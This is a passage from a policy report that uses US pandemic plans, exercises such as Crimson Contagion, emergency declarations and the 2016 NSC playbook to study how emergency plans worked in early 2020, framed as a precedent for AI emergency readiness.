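# Pandemic preparedness planning as a precedent for AI emergency readiness

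## Pandemic plans, exercises and emergency declarations before COVID-19

In pandemic preparedness planning, governments decide before an outbreak who will take charge, what signal will start the response, which legal powers officials can use and what supplies they will need. By the end of 2019, when a new disease appeared in Wuhan, China, the United States, the United Kingdom and many other states had written pandemic plans, rehearsed them and passed emergency laws. Within about three months, governments had either used these preparations against COVID-19 or failed to use them.

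Governments now face a similar planning task for an AI emergency, meaning a time-critical threat to public safety or national security caused by an AI system or its misuse. The record of 2020 is some of the best evidence available on how emergency plans work in an actual emergency. The common summary of that record, that plans existed but institutions failed to act on them, may be true of some plans and false of others. Checking it requires a few defined terms, a timeline of early 2020 and a fixed set of questions.

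### Plans, triggers and lead agencies

The United States had plans for biological emergencies at several levels of detail. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes them in *Biodefense After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021). The National Response Framework covers disasters of every kind. Beneath it, the Biological Incident Annex, revised in 2017, divides up roles and legal authorities for outbreaks and biological attacks. The Pandemic Crisis Action Plan of 2018 was more concrete and dealt only with viruses that might cause a pandemic. Agencies adapted it for COVID-19 and issued the new version on 13 March 2020.

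A playbook is a document that lists the questions to ask, the decisions to make and the bodies responsible at each stage of an emergency. To know when to move from one stage to the next, its users need triggers. A trigger is an observable event that a plan names as the signal to begin a stated action. For example, in February 2020 a joint mission of Chinese and international experts recommended that any country with imported cases immediately activate the highest level of its national response protocols (WHO, 2020). The trigger here is an imported case. A trigger is only useful if somebody can observe it in time, which can be difficult because, according to the Biological Incident Annex, officials will be making decisions before they know the cause of an outbreak or how it spreads.

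The lead agency, called the lead government department in Britain, is the department that a plan names to direct the whole government's response. In the American annexes, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads when an outbreak affects human health, and the Department of Agriculture leads when it affects animals or crops. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles hurricanes and floods, may help coordinate the response in complex cases.

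Planners also have to choose what to plan for. British planners worked from a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe version of a risk that they judged plausible enough to plan for, and most pandemic plans used influenza as their model. The alternative is capability-based planning, which builds abilities useful in many scenarios instead of a script for the most likely one. The US National Preparedness Goal is closer to this approach, with a list of 32 core capabilities, such as logistics and information sharing, that aren't specific to one type of disaster. Under either approach, planners have two kinds of tools against a disease. Medical countermeasures are vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment. Non-pharmaceutical interventions slow the spread by other means, such as isolation, school closure and stay-at-home orders.

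### Exercises and after-action reports

Governments rehearse plans in exercises, and the type of exercise limits what anyone can learn from it. *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), the US doctrine for designing and evaluating exercises, provides the definitions used here. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario with a facilitator and deploy no staff or equipment. In a functional exercise, agencies respond to a simulated event in real time, using their actual coordination centres and procedures. Controllers introduce scripted developments, and evaluators compare what people do with what the plan requires. The movement of people and supplies is usually still simulated.

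A tabletop exercise can reveal that two departments both believe they are in charge, and a functional exercise can reveal that a state's request for masks goes to the wrong office. Neither will show whether the masks are in the warehouse, because neither involves moving real supplies.

An after-action report describes what an exercise or real response showed and what should be fixed. HSEEP pairs it with an improvement plan that lists the corrective actions, the people responsible and a timeline.

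The United States regularly rehearsed for biological emergencies before COVID-19. GAO counted 74 biological exercises between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department or agency, with at least three every year. They ranged from a tabletop exercise with two federal agencies and one state to an exercise with 18 federal agencies and 12 states. Of the 71 exercises whose scenarios GAO identified, 24 dealt with deliberate attacks, 22 with natural influenza, 13 with other natural human diseases, and 12 with diseases of animals or plants.

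GAO obtained detailed documentation for only 42 of the 74. Agencies said they had never produced an after-action report for some and could find no record of one for others. GAO then read 19 reports closely, 11 from exercises and eight from the real outbreaks of H1N1 influenza, Ebola and Zika, and found 155 areas for improvement that concerned more than one department. Of these, 54 were about coordinating the response and 52 about managing information. GAO chose the 19 by judgement, so the proportions may not hold for all exercises. Still, the same weaknesses recurred throughout the decade, and the agencies had no routine for reviewing their results together to find out why.

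Health departments also lose track of plans when staff leave. The National Academies' *Future Planning for the Public Health Emergency Preparedness Enterprise* (2023) records a workshop example from Jennifer Nuzzo, director of Brown University's Pandemic Center. When asked about their ability to distribute vaccines, health departments said that there were plans somewhere but that the person who oversaw them had left.

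### Emergency declarations

A plan assigns tasks, and a declaration can make legal powers and money available for them. Four instruments recur in the history of 2020.

The US health secretary can declare a public health emergency (PHE) under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act for causes that include a significant outbreak or a bioterrorist attack. The declaration lasts 90 days unless the secretary ends or renews it (Lee, Lister and colleagues, 2021, *Federal Emergency and Major Disaster Declarations for the COVID-19 Pandemic*). It lets the secretary make grants, sign contracts and relax certain rules.

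The Stafford Act lets the president send federal disaster aid to supplement state efforts, normally after a governor asks for it. The president made the COVID-19 declaration without such a request, which is rare. The declaration left HHS as lead agency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Stafford Act Emergency Declaration for COVID-19*.

The National Emergencies Act lets the president declare a national emergency without a request from any state. MACPAC, a commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, notes that the declaration only activates emergency powers in other statutes, and that the president must specify which ones.

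The International Health Regulations (IHR) are the binding rules under which states report outbreaks and the World Health Organization (WHO) issues alarms and recommendations. Under these rules, the head of the WHO can declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a formal alarm, on the advice of a committee of independent experts. In 2020 the committee could only advise for or against a PHEIC, with no intermediate level of warning.

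Most of the powers that follow a US emergency declaration take effect only when an official uses them. Lee and colleagues distinguish these from assistance that begins by law once a declaration exists. A government can therefore declare an emergency and change little. A public health emergency (PHE) declaration does not by itself allow the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), which permits the use of an unapproved test, drug, vaccine or device in a declared emergency. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As*, guidance from the preparedness office within HHS, explains that the HHS secretary must issue a different declaration for that.

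### From the first reports to lockdown

The table covers the twelve weeks from the first international notice to the British lockdown. The outbreak began earlier, and Xu (2020), in *Timeline*, dates the first known case to 8 December 2019. The entries on the WHO's actions come from its own chronology, which gives precise dates but is also the organisation's account of its own conduct.

| Date | Event |
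|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's China office picks up a Wuhan health authority statement on cases of "viral pneumonia" |
| 5 January 2020 | WHO shares details with member states and publishes its first outbreak notice |
| 9 January | WHO reports that Chinese authorities have identified a novel coronavirus |
| 11 January | Scientists publish the virus's genome; Chinese media report the first death |
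| 13 January | Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China |
| 14 January | WHO calls limited human-to-human spread possible, and relays that Chinese investigators have found no clear evidence of it |
| 20–21 January | China, then WHO's regional office, confirms human-to-human spread |
| 21 January | The United States reports its first confirmed case |
| 22–23 January | WHO's expert committee splits evenly on whether to advise a PHEIC |
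| 23 January | China locks down Wuhan |
| 30 January | WHO declares a PHEIC, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |
| 31 January | US health secretary declares a PHE, backdated to 27 January |
| 24 February | The joint mission warns that much of the world is not ready to copy China's containment measures |
| 7 March | WHO marks the passing of 100,000 confirmed cases worldwide |
| 9 March | Italy announces a national lockdown |
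| 11 March | WHO describes COVID-19 as a pandemic |
| 13 March | US president declares emergencies under the National Emergencies Act and the Stafford Act |
| 14–17 March | Spain, then France, imposes a national lockdown |
| 19 March | California issues the first statewide stay-at-home order in the US |
| 23 March | The UK announces a national lockdown |

When the WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March, the word was a description and had no legal force under the IHR. The WHO had declared a public health emergency of international concern, its formal alarm, 41 days earlier. The public statements of 14 January did not reflect everything that officials in China believed. That day, according to the Lowy Institute's *Timeline of China’s COVID-19 Response*, national health officials warned of a major public health event in a closed conference call. A foreign government that waited for confirmed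 human-to-human spread before acting would have waited another week.

In the United States, the president's two declarations came 52 days after the first reported case. Agencies can act without a presidential declaration, so the gap does not prove that the government was idle, but it does raise the question of how much difference declaring a week earlier would have made.

### What delay costs

An epidemic that nothing is slowing down grows by doubling. The effect of waiting follows from the length of the delay and the time infections take to double:

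growth factor = 2^(delay / doubling time)

If infections double every three days, a two-week delay in government action allows about 4.7 doublings, which multiplies the number of people infected by roughly 25. If 1,000 people had caught the virus by the earlier date, about 25,000 would have caught it by the later one.

The example assumes that the doubling time stays at three days for the whole fortnight, so people do not become more careful on their own and too few are immune to slow the virus. It counts all infections, including undetected ones, and compares only the size of the outbreak at the two possible starting dates. Inferring a ratio of final deaths would also require assuming that the same measures work equally well on the larger outbreak, which is doubtful once hospitals are full and contact tracers cannot keep up.

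The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. At six days, the same two-week delay multiplies infections by five. The WHO's early figures imply a doubling time of about six days, with confirmed cases outside China rising from 98 on 30 January to 176 on 4 February. But those counts are a poor guide to uncontrolled spread, because they included many travellers and depended on who was being tested. Three days is a plausible doubling time for a fast outbreak. The 25-fold increase it produces illustrates the possible scale of the effect, but does not measure how much any particular government's delay increased infections.

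Reversing the growth in infections during a delay also usually takes longer than the delay itself. If restrictions then halve infections every week (again an illustrative figure), undoing the 4.7 doublings from a two-week delay takes 4.7 weeks of extra restrictions.

Fast growth also makes it hard to choose a trigger for a plan. With a three-day doubling time, half of all infections occurred in the last three days, and hardly any of those people have a test result yet. If a plan waits for confirmed cases to reach a threshold, the outbreak will always be larger than the confirmed count when the response begins.

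### Four questions for judging a plan

At the workshop where Nuzzo spoke, Ali Khan, a public health dean at the University of Nebraska Medical Center, said the United States had never fully implemented its preparedness plans or taken them seriously. He also said the country could have done really well with a different playbook, because the one it followed treated the virus too much like influenza. Both criticisms may be right, but the problems have different remedies. If the plan was good, the remedy is to get officials to follow it or to remove whatever stopped them, but if it suited the virus poorly, following it more faithfully might have made things worse.

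To distinguish such claims, the following chapters assess each plan using four questions, which were written for this report and are not an established method.

1. Was the plan consulted? Did the people making decisions open it, or at least know what was in it?
2. Was it triggered? Did the event that it named as a signal occur, and did anyone treat that event as the signal?
3. Was it carried out? Did the bodies it named do what it assigned to them, and did they have the money, staff and legal power to do so?
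4. Did it help, or would it have helped?

A plan can do well on one question and badly on another. Officials may follow a plan they have not read because its procedures have become habit, or they may read it closely and find that it assigns the main task to an agency with no budget for it. Whether a plan helped is the hardest question to answer. If a government carried out its plan, the results can be examined, although many other factors affected them. Any answer about a plan that was not carried out is an estimate of what would have happened and deserves less confidence.

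## The 2016 White House pandemic playbook and the office meant to use it

*How Trump Gutted Obama's Pandemic-Preparedness Systems* (Tracy, 2020) describes a mad scramble inside the White House to track and contain Ebola after the first reports from Guinea in March 2014. Civil servants afterwards wrote a guide to help the government handle the next epidemic better, according to Axios' *Road not taken* (2020). The guide became the *Playbook for Early Response to High-Consequence Emerging Infectious Disease Threats* (2016) of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security questions that involve several departments. NSC staff marked the 69-page document "Not for Public Distribution", and the news outlet Politico first made it public in March 2020.

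### What the playbook contains

The playbook is closer to a meeting agenda than to an operational plan. Some of the decisions it lists may have to go up through the NSC's committees to the president. The playbook calls its approach capabilities-based, because the government would need the same kinds of answers about every new disease. It refers to the existing process "or its successor" because a new president might reorganise the committees.

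The questions come in two sets, or rubrics. The international rubric applies to outbreaks abroad with no confirmed cases on US territory. The domestic rubric covers the response at home, but it overlaps with the international one because its early stages also begin with cases anywhere in the world. Both start at normal operations and rise through "elevated threat" and "credible threat" to three stages of active response.

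Officials judge the risk on four dimensions: the epidemiology, the humanitarian impact, the security and politics of the affected region, and the potential for spread or public concern in the United States. The ratings depend on the quality of their judgement. An appendix to the playbook applies the method to West Africa in March 2014, and the result is "monitor", because experts were already in the field and expected to contain the outbreak quickly, as they had earlier ones. If officials had used the dashboard at the time, they might well have made the same slow start that led to the playbook.

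The playbook covers coronaviruses. It sorts dangerous pathogens into three tiers by how they spread, and the first tier, for respiratory threats, includes novel influenza viruses, smallpox and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also lists "novel coronaviruses" as a group among the pathogens that should cause heightened concern.

Ron Klain, who had coordinated the Obama administration's Ebola response, emphasized the playbook's coronavirus entry in an interview for Good Morning America's *'They didn't run the plays'*. He also described the playbook as a step-by-step process for expanding the response, including testing and tracing. That description is generous, since the playbook's guidance on testing consists mostly of questions. At the elevated stage, officials should find out whether state and local authorities have the diagnostic capacity to trace an outbreak. At the credible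 stage, they should ask whether that capacity is keeping up, whether results arrive in time and how confident they are that they're detecting cases. Later they decide whether to send diagnostic teams and whether a new disease requires emergency use authorizations.

The entries on protective equipment follow the same pattern. Officials check whether health workers have enough. If the workers do, officials identify the signal that supplies are about to run out. If not, they consider releasing equipment from the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of medical supplies. Under the domestic rubric, officials identify funding sources at the credible stage. The international rubric recommends deciding early whether to ask Congress for more money.

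The domestic rubric does not specify how many tests or masks to obtain, or who should pay for them. The playbook states that its international rubric is not a comprehensive concept of operations, meaning a full account of who does what and with which resources. For the domestic response, it includes only a short concept of operations in an appendix. Its list of community measures includes home isolation, school closures, telework and cancelled gatherings, but no general stay-at-home orders, so a president who followed the playbook closely in 2020 would still have had to improvise on lockdowns.

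### The domestic triggers and the events of early 2020

The chronology of early 2020 gives a rough date for each stage of the domestic rubric, though two of the dates are ranges because some triggers are loosely worded.

| Stage and trigger | When events met it | Decisions due at that stage | What the federal government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elevated threat: one human case of a pathogen of pandemic potential, anywhere | 9 January, when the WHO reported a novel coronavirus | Assess the need to develop or buy countermeasures; choose a credible spokesperson | Declared no emergency |
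| Credible threat: several confirmed human cases, anywhere | By 13 January, when Thailand reported a case | Find funding; consider a PHE and travel restrictions | Restricted travel from China and declared a PHE, both at the end of January |
| First response stage: efficient, sustained human-to-human spread anywhere, or a PHE | Between 20 and 31 January | Buy and distribute protective equipment; prepare emergency authorizations | Eased FDA limits on testing only at the end of February |
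| Second response stage: rising US cases or an overburdened health system, or a state request for help | Between late January and 13 March | Draw on the stockpile; prioritise industrial production | Left hospitals and states still searching for equipment in late March |
| Third response stage: continued growth with long-term disruption, or a Stafford Act declaration | 13 March at the latest | Protect essential services; support state and local officials | Declared two national emergencies on 13 March |

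The date of the first response stage depends on what counts as "efficient and sustained" spread. On 20 January Chinese officials confirmed only that the virus was passing between people. The lockdown of Wuhan three days later was good evidence that the spread was efficient and sustained, but an official who wanted to wait could have done so until the health secretary's declaration on 31 January.

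The second response stage is even harder to date. If its trigger means any rise in US cases, it was met in late January, when they went from one to a handful. If it means more cases than a state can cope with, it was met much later, and an official would have needed test results to see it coming. This stage includes decisions about the stockpile and industrial production, so the playbook's least precise trigger governed some of its most urgent purchases. The playbook partly allowed for this with a note that all the later questions might arise early in a fast-moving incident.

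Two of the triggers, a public health emergency declaration and a Stafford Act declaration, are also circular because the government itself decides whether to make them. Leaders who are reluctant to act will also be reluctant to make either declaration, so these triggers will follow a decision to act instead of prompting it.

The administration made two of the decisions that the table lists for the credible stage, the travel restrictions and the PHE, about two and a half weeks after the trigger. Testing went worse. According to National Review's *The Truth About the National Security Council’s Pandemic Team* (2020), two former Trump administration officials, Luciana Borio and Scott Gottlieb, warned in the Wall Street Journal on 28 January that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would struggle to keep up with screening if cases increased. Their warning addressed the playbook's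 question about diagnostic capacity, and it came at about the start of the first response stage. The New York Times later described a series of missed chances to widen testing, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* citation. Asking the playbook's question in January might have exposed the problem sooner, but it would not have removed the rules that held tests back, which a later chapter covers.

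The playbook's potential effect is easier to estimate for protective equipment. Axios estimated on 26 March that the document's recommendations called for collecting masks and gloves at least two months earlier, which fits a first response stage in late January. Starting on 31 January instead of 13 March would have gained six weeks. Orders would probably have gone in earlier, but that could not have made up for a decade of not buying masks. Government scientists estimated in 2015 that a severe influenza outbreak would require at least 1.7 billion N95 respirators, according to a Bloomberg report that National Review cites. Congress had paid for 104 million in 2006, about 6 per cent of that number, and the stockpile gave out roughly three-quarters of its inventory during the 2009 influenza pandemic without rebuilding it. The United States also depended on foreign producers.

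### Had newer plans replaced it?

Dan Diamond and Nahal Toosi of Politico reported in March 2020 that the administration had not followed the playbook. According to Axios's summary of their report, officials were briefed on it in 2017 but never fully adopted it as strategy. Tom Bossert, then the president's homeland security adviser, was enthusiastic about it, according to The Week's *The White House ignored a literal 'pandemic playbook'*, but he lost his job in 2018. It remained unclear whether the later failure to use it was an oversight or a choice.

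An unnamed NSC official told Politico that the NSC knew of the playbook, but that it was "quite dated" and that strategic and operational policies published since had superseded it. The official said the plan then in use was more detailed and applied lessons from both the playbook and a recent Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

The quoted reply doesn't name these policies, but there are few candidates. The 2018 *National Biodefense Strategy*, which covers natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks, fits the word "strategic", as does the presidential memorandum that accompanied it. The operational candidates are the 2017 Biological Incident Annex and the 2018 Pandemic Crisis Action Plan. The plan "we are executing now" was most likely the COVID-19 version of the crisis action plan.

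The reply has some merit. The playbook's domestic rubric was based on the annex and an earlier crisis action plan, and was meant to complement both. After agencies revised those documents, an official could reasonably have used the new editions instead of the playbook.

But the newer documents served different purposes. A national strategy sets aims, but officials can't use it to run a meeting in the third week of January. FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* guides federal agencies' own planning, whereas the playbook was for the White House committees that settle questions between agencies. None of the newer documents is an obvious replacement for the playbook's international rubric, the half designed for the weeks before the first US case.

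The bigger problem with the official's reply is timing. By 13 March, when agencies issued the COVID-19 version of the crisis plan, events had already met the trigger for every stage in the playbook. If the 2018 edition was the working plan before that date, the reply only changes which plan the government should have followed in January. The chapter on leadership covers whether agencies carried out the plan and who was supposed to lead them.

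So Politico's central claim stands, since even the official did not say that anyone was using the playbook to run the response. But "ignored" may be too strong if, as the official said, the playbook's lessons reached the later plan. On the four questions, some officials knew of the playbook, its triggers occurred, and the government made several of the listed decisions on its own schedule.

### The directorate and the 2018 merger

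The NSC's Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense kept the playbook, according to The Week. The Obama administration had set up the directorate to prepare for pandemics, according to a Washington Post fact-check excerpted by KFF Health News. Beth Cameron, a civil servant, headed it. In a March 2020 opinion article reprinted by the NZ Herald, she described its work as promoting measurable assessments of countries' preparedness, helping to finance efforts to close the gaps, and strengthening international disease surveillance. She stayed at the White House after the change of administration, briefed the new national security and homeland security advisers in person, and left in March 2017 with her office intact.

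In 2018 John Bolton, the president's third national security adviser, merged Cameron's former office with the directorates for arms control and nonproliferation and for terrorism with weapons of mass destruction. The combined directorate was called "counterproliferation and biodefense". NTI, the security non-profit where Cameron later worked, dates the change to May 2018 and says it dissolved the office and left the country less prepared. Cameron argued in the Washington Post that the change had clearly contributed to a "sluggish domestic response".

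Tim Morrison, who led the merged directorate for about a year, answered her in the same newspaper with *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office* (Morrison, 2020). He wrote that the NSC staff had grown too large and that cuts to it had not affected the biodefense team. He also thought the merger strengthened the work by bringing related experts together. He pointed out that the same team had drafted the biodefense strategy and coordinated the US response to the Ebola epidemic in Congo. He told Lucas (2020), in *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office*, that the merger had removed layers from the reporting chain, which, if true, would have made decisions faster.

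Cameron and Morrison agree on most of the facts. The separate directorate ended, and a biodefense staff continued inside a larger one. Cameron's criticism is about speed, while most of Morrison's defence is about staff and functions. The White House could keep every expert and still lose its only senior official working solely on epidemics. Both had a stake in the dispute, since Cameron had run the old office and Morrison had run the new one.

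An article in National Review, whose author was, like Morrison, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, sided with Bolton and Morrison. It points out that presidents routinely reorganise the NSC and that the Obama administration had eliminated or absorbed several directorates, including the one for the Ebola response. This shows that mergers are normal but not that they are harmless, and the Ebola directorate ended when that epidemic was waning. The article also cites the strategies that the NSC produced after the merger, but concedes that writing about pandemics doesn't prove readiness for one. In November 2019, before the outbreak, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had recommended restoring the directorate, as Lucas acknowledges. Hindsight therefore cannot explain the recommendation, although it is still expert opinion and not a measurement of speed.

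Internal records could largely settle the dispute. Staff lists from before and after the merger would show how many people worked full time on epidemics, a number Morrison did not give. The committees' calendars would show when officials first met about Wuhan, who called the meeting and how long each decision waited for a more senior committee. The same records for Zika, which the White House handled under the old structure, and for the Congo epidemic, which began under the new one, would allow a comparison that does not depend on COVID-19 alone.

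The most useful evidence would be the memos that the merged directorate sent to its superiors in January 2020. According to National Review, the president restricted travel from China partly on the advice of his NSC team. If the team recognised the danger that early and also pressed for tests and masks, then the people above it were responsible for the delay, and a separate directorate would have sent its warnings to the same people. If the team pressed for travel restrictions and little else, Cameron's case is stronger, because her office's playbook would have prompted the team to consider tests, masks and funding.

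### An office created by law

President Joe Biden restored the directorate in 2021. Congress then tried to make the function harder to abolish by creating an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) within the Executive Office of the President. It did so through the PREVENT Pandemics Act, passed in December 2022 as part of a large spending bill. The act requires a director appointed by the president and a report to Congress every two years, according to a summary in *Congress Builds a Safety Net (Part 2)*, from the opinion newsletter Malone News.

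The White House launched the office in July 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a surgeon and retired Air Force major general. He also held the older post of NSC senior director for global health security and biodefense, HSToday reported. The office took over from the White House teams for COVID-19 and mpox. It later led the domestic response to outbreaks including bird flu and mapped government spending on medical countermeasures, according to a Think Global Health article by one of its former leaders.

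Accounts of the office's size differ, but they agree that it then shrank. Its former leader counted more than 20 experts, Goodman's March 2025 report for CNN gave about 20, and NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* put the peak at 15, in 2024. The second Trump administration inherited six staff members, by Think Global Health's count, and appointed no director. In March 2025 the office was about to shrink to one person, and by the end of June it had no staff.

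News outlets reported in February 2025 that Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert and former head of the Army's infectious disease institute, would run OPPR. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* describes specialists' relief at the news. The former OPPR leader maintains that the appointment never happened and that Parker instead led the NSC's own directorate for biosecurity and pandemic response. He resigned in July 2025, after which both bodies were empty. Unlike the NSC directorate of 2018, which existed at the president's discretion, OPPR was created by statute. For a year this made little practical difference, because Congress could create the office but had no quick way to make a president staff it.

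In early July 2026, during a large Ebola epidemic in Congo and several outbreaks at home, the White House put Sara Brenner, a former FDA official, in charge of OPPR. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. NOTUS therefore counted one person in OPPR and one specialist outside it. Former officials praised both appointments but considered two people far too few, and one said that nobody could run the office "as an army of one". A White House spokesperson replied that three councils, including the NSC, were handling pandemic preparedness with the agencies.

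OPPR's staff wrote a new outbreak playbook under Biden and gave it to the NSC in 2025 as the office emptied. A former official told NOTUS that the administration had probably consulted it since, but the official did not know whether anyone was following it. Like the 2016 document, it passed to an administration that had not written it, and most of the people who knew it best had left.

In mid-November 2026, KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as OPPR's director and the post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant. On 30 November, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that Brenner would become acting commissioner of the FDA, according to ABC News' *What to know about acting FDA Commissioner Dr. Sara Brenner* (2026). Her move leaves OPPR empty again unless she keeps both jobs or the White House has hired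 other staff since July.

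## What Crimson Contagion and Event 201 found, and what was done about it

The Biological Incident Annex of 2017 and the Pandemic Crisis Action Plan of 2018 were the two plans most likely to have replaced the White House playbook. HHS rehearsed both in Crimson Contagion, a large exercise it ran five months before the first US case of COVID-19. Many of the problems participants met in the exercise recurred in 2020.

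### The design of Crimson Contagion

After the 2009 influenza pandemic, Ebola and Zika, HHS concluded that the government needed practice at emergencies in which FEMA is not the lead agency, and it designed a series of exercises to provide that practice, according to its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). The series began with an internal tabletop exercise on 23–24 January 2019. A second tabletop exercise in April included Chicago and Illinois. In May, federal agencies, the participating states and the National Security Council (NSC) held a seminar on how the federal government would organise itself.

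The functional exercise followed on 13–16 August. Participants included 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations. Over 35 operations centres took part.

In the scenario, tourists in China catch a new strain of H7N9 bird flu and fly home, and doctors find the first US case in Chicago. The US stockpile of H7N9 vaccine does not match the new strain and can be used only as a first, priming dose. The scenario includes forecasts of 110 million illnesses, 7.7 million hospitalisations and 586,000 deaths in the United States.

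Crimson Contagion began 47 days after the first US case in its scenario. By then the fictional health secretary had declared a public health emergency and the WHO had declared a pandemic. In the COVID-19 epidemic, day 47 fell on 8 March 2020. Participants therefore did not practise the weeks in which officials had to decide whether a distant outbreak was a threat. The playbook's early triggers cover those weeks.

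The choice of influenza also affected which problems the exercise could reveal. Antiviral drugs worked against the fictional virus, and none of the main findings concerns the approval of new tests, which became a serious problem in 2020. GAO found that HHS had also not practised bringing citizens home from an outbreak abroad. When the first flight from Wuhan reached its quarantine site, the HHS agencies there were confused about who was in charge.

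### Authority, money and supplies

Participants could not agree on who was in command. Both plans name HHS as lead agency for a pandemic, but a 2003 presidential directive gives the lead to the secretary of homeland security. A 2016 directive allows a department with no tradition of managing disasters to lead in an unusual emergency, but gives it no way to assign tasks to other departments or pay for them. FEMA can do both in a hurricane.

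Some officials concluded that HHS would direct the whole response, while others thought it would lead only the medical part and FEMA would manage the effects on the rest of society. The exercise followed the second interpretation. HHS and FEMA then both sent briefings for senior leaders to the NSC, and recipients could not tell which was official. On 15 August the NSC called an online meeting at short notice, and 24 of the 29 invited departments and agencies joined. Participants remained unsure whether FEMA or HHS would assign their tasks.

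Funding depended partly on the same question. After a Stafford Act declaration, FEMA can spend from its Disaster Relief Fund. HHS judged that the fund would probably be unavailable, because the act's definition of a major disaster does not mention a pandemic. HHS had little money of its own, since Congress had rarely put anything into the Public Health Emergency Fund. HHS estimated it would need more than $10 billion as soon as scientists identified a new pandemic strain. Participants put the cost of manufacturing vaccine alone at $6.2 billion. An emergency request to Congress can take "upwards of two months", and in that time other countries would be buying the available masks, drugs and tests.

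In 2019, HHS recognised that the Stafford Act's broader category of "emergency" could include a pandemic, but nobody had settled whether the government would use it that way. HHS thought a nationwide emergency declaration unlikely without requests from governors. This was too pessimistic, as the president made one in March 2020.

HHS concluded that the United States lacked the factories or raw materials for almost all the medical countermeasures it would need, including vaccines, syringes and N95 masks. Imports would not fill the gap, because world production would also fall short and countries would keep supplies for their own citizens.

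One possible remedy was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government put its own orders first and control how scarce materials are distributed. Participants could not work out whether or how it applied to a pandemic. The after-action report is inconsistent too. HHS counts pandemic response among activities related to national defence in one passage, but stresses in another that the definition of national defence does not explicitly include health care resources.

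States had more mundane problems. They had no standard form for requesting supplies, so they sent essay-style requests. Federal offices often failed to acknowledge these, so the states sent them again, which added to the backlog. Three federal offices tracked supplies in different systems. One state asked for its full allocation of ventilators, and HHS refused because it assessed the state's needs differently. HHS and the CDC agreed orally that states could redirect certain grants to the response, but never sent the written approval states needed to spend the money.

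School closures were harder than several states had expected. The CDC advised them to delay opening schools by six weeks. Chicago's health department estimated that closures would cost the city about $40 million a week. States were less willing to follow the advice without a promise of federal money.

Some of these difficulties came partly from the exercise itself. The CDC did not use all the systems it would use in a real pandemic, which helps explain why states received so little information. The findings on authority and funding are more reliable because they follow from laws and directives that would have been the same in a real emergency.

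### From August to January

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13–16 August 2019 | Functional exercise |
| October 2019 | HHS prepares a draft after-action report |
| 9 December 2019 | Date of the covering message by Robert Kadlec, the HHS assistant secretary for preparedness |
| 31 December 2019 | WHO's China office picks up the Wuhan statement |
| January 2020 | Date on the cover of the final report |
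| 21 January 2020 | First confirmed US case |

HHS knew the main findings well before the final report. Its October draft, *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Key Findings*, already listed the conflicting authorities, the lack of money and the confusion over the Defense Production Act. In the draft summary, HHS wrote that the supply chain "cannot" meet worldwide demand. It changed this to "may not" in the final summary but kept "cannot" in the body of the final report.

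HHS officials told GAO that they had been unable to address the findings because they were busy responding to COVID-19. FEMA officials said that they could not put solutions in place before the response began. The HHS explanation covers the period from January 2020, but the first notice from Wuhan came 137 days after the exercise ended. The table below lists what the agencies could plausibly have done in that time. The last column is an estimate.

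| Finding | Age of the problem | Feasible by the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Two directives point to different lead agencies | Since 2016 | A written White House decision on who leads |
| HHS cannot assign tasks to other departments | Since 2016 at the latest | Draft agreements with the main departments; full powers needed an executive order or a law |
| Doubts about disaster funds and the Defense Production Act | The only earlier Stafford Act declarations for a disease were two for West Nile virus in 2000 | Legal opinions and a briefing for agencies |
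| No money ready for a pandemic | Decades; the law authorising the emergency fund dates from 1983 | A prepared request to Congress, which would still have had to approve the money |
| Too little domestic manufacturing | At least since the 2009 pandemic ran down the mask stockpile | A map of suppliers and some early orders; new factories take longer |
| No standard process for state requests | Unclear | Adoption of a request form that FEMA already used |

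Most of the quick remedies were paperwork, such as legal opinions. They would have saved time in February and March 2020, when officials had to settle these questions during the outbreak, but they would not have increased the supply of masks. The remedies that would have helped most needed money from Congress or years of construction, so it is unfair to blame the shortages of 2020 on what HHS failed to do in the autumn of 2019.

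Inaction in the years before Crimson Contagion is harder to excuse, because the exercise largely confirmed weaknesses that agencies had already seen. After a 2010 exercise on an anthrax attack, the Department of Homeland Security reported that states needed a better understanding of what information each federal agency wanted from them. After another anthrax exercise in 2015, the Defense Department found that the government as a whole lacked surge capacity for a biological attack.

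Officials did learn some things without a formal process. HHS and FEMA leaders met every day of the exercise, and on the first day they sketched how the two agencies would work together when FEMA was not in charge. Homeland security officials later told GAO that the agencies coordinated better in 2020, as shown by their practice of placing staff together. The 13 March 2020 version of the crisis action plan also described separate structures for a response led by HHS and one led by FEMA. The exercise had exposed a gap in this part of the plan, though GAO does not attribute the change to the exercise. FEMA took over the lead that month, as the next chapter explains.

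### Event 201 and Clade X

On 18 October 2019, two months after Crimson Contagion, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held a pandemic exercise at a New York hotel with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. They called it Event 201 because the WHO responds to about 200 epidemic events a year and the simulated pandemic would be the next one, as Freethink's *The next pandemic is out there. Is the private sector ready?* explains.

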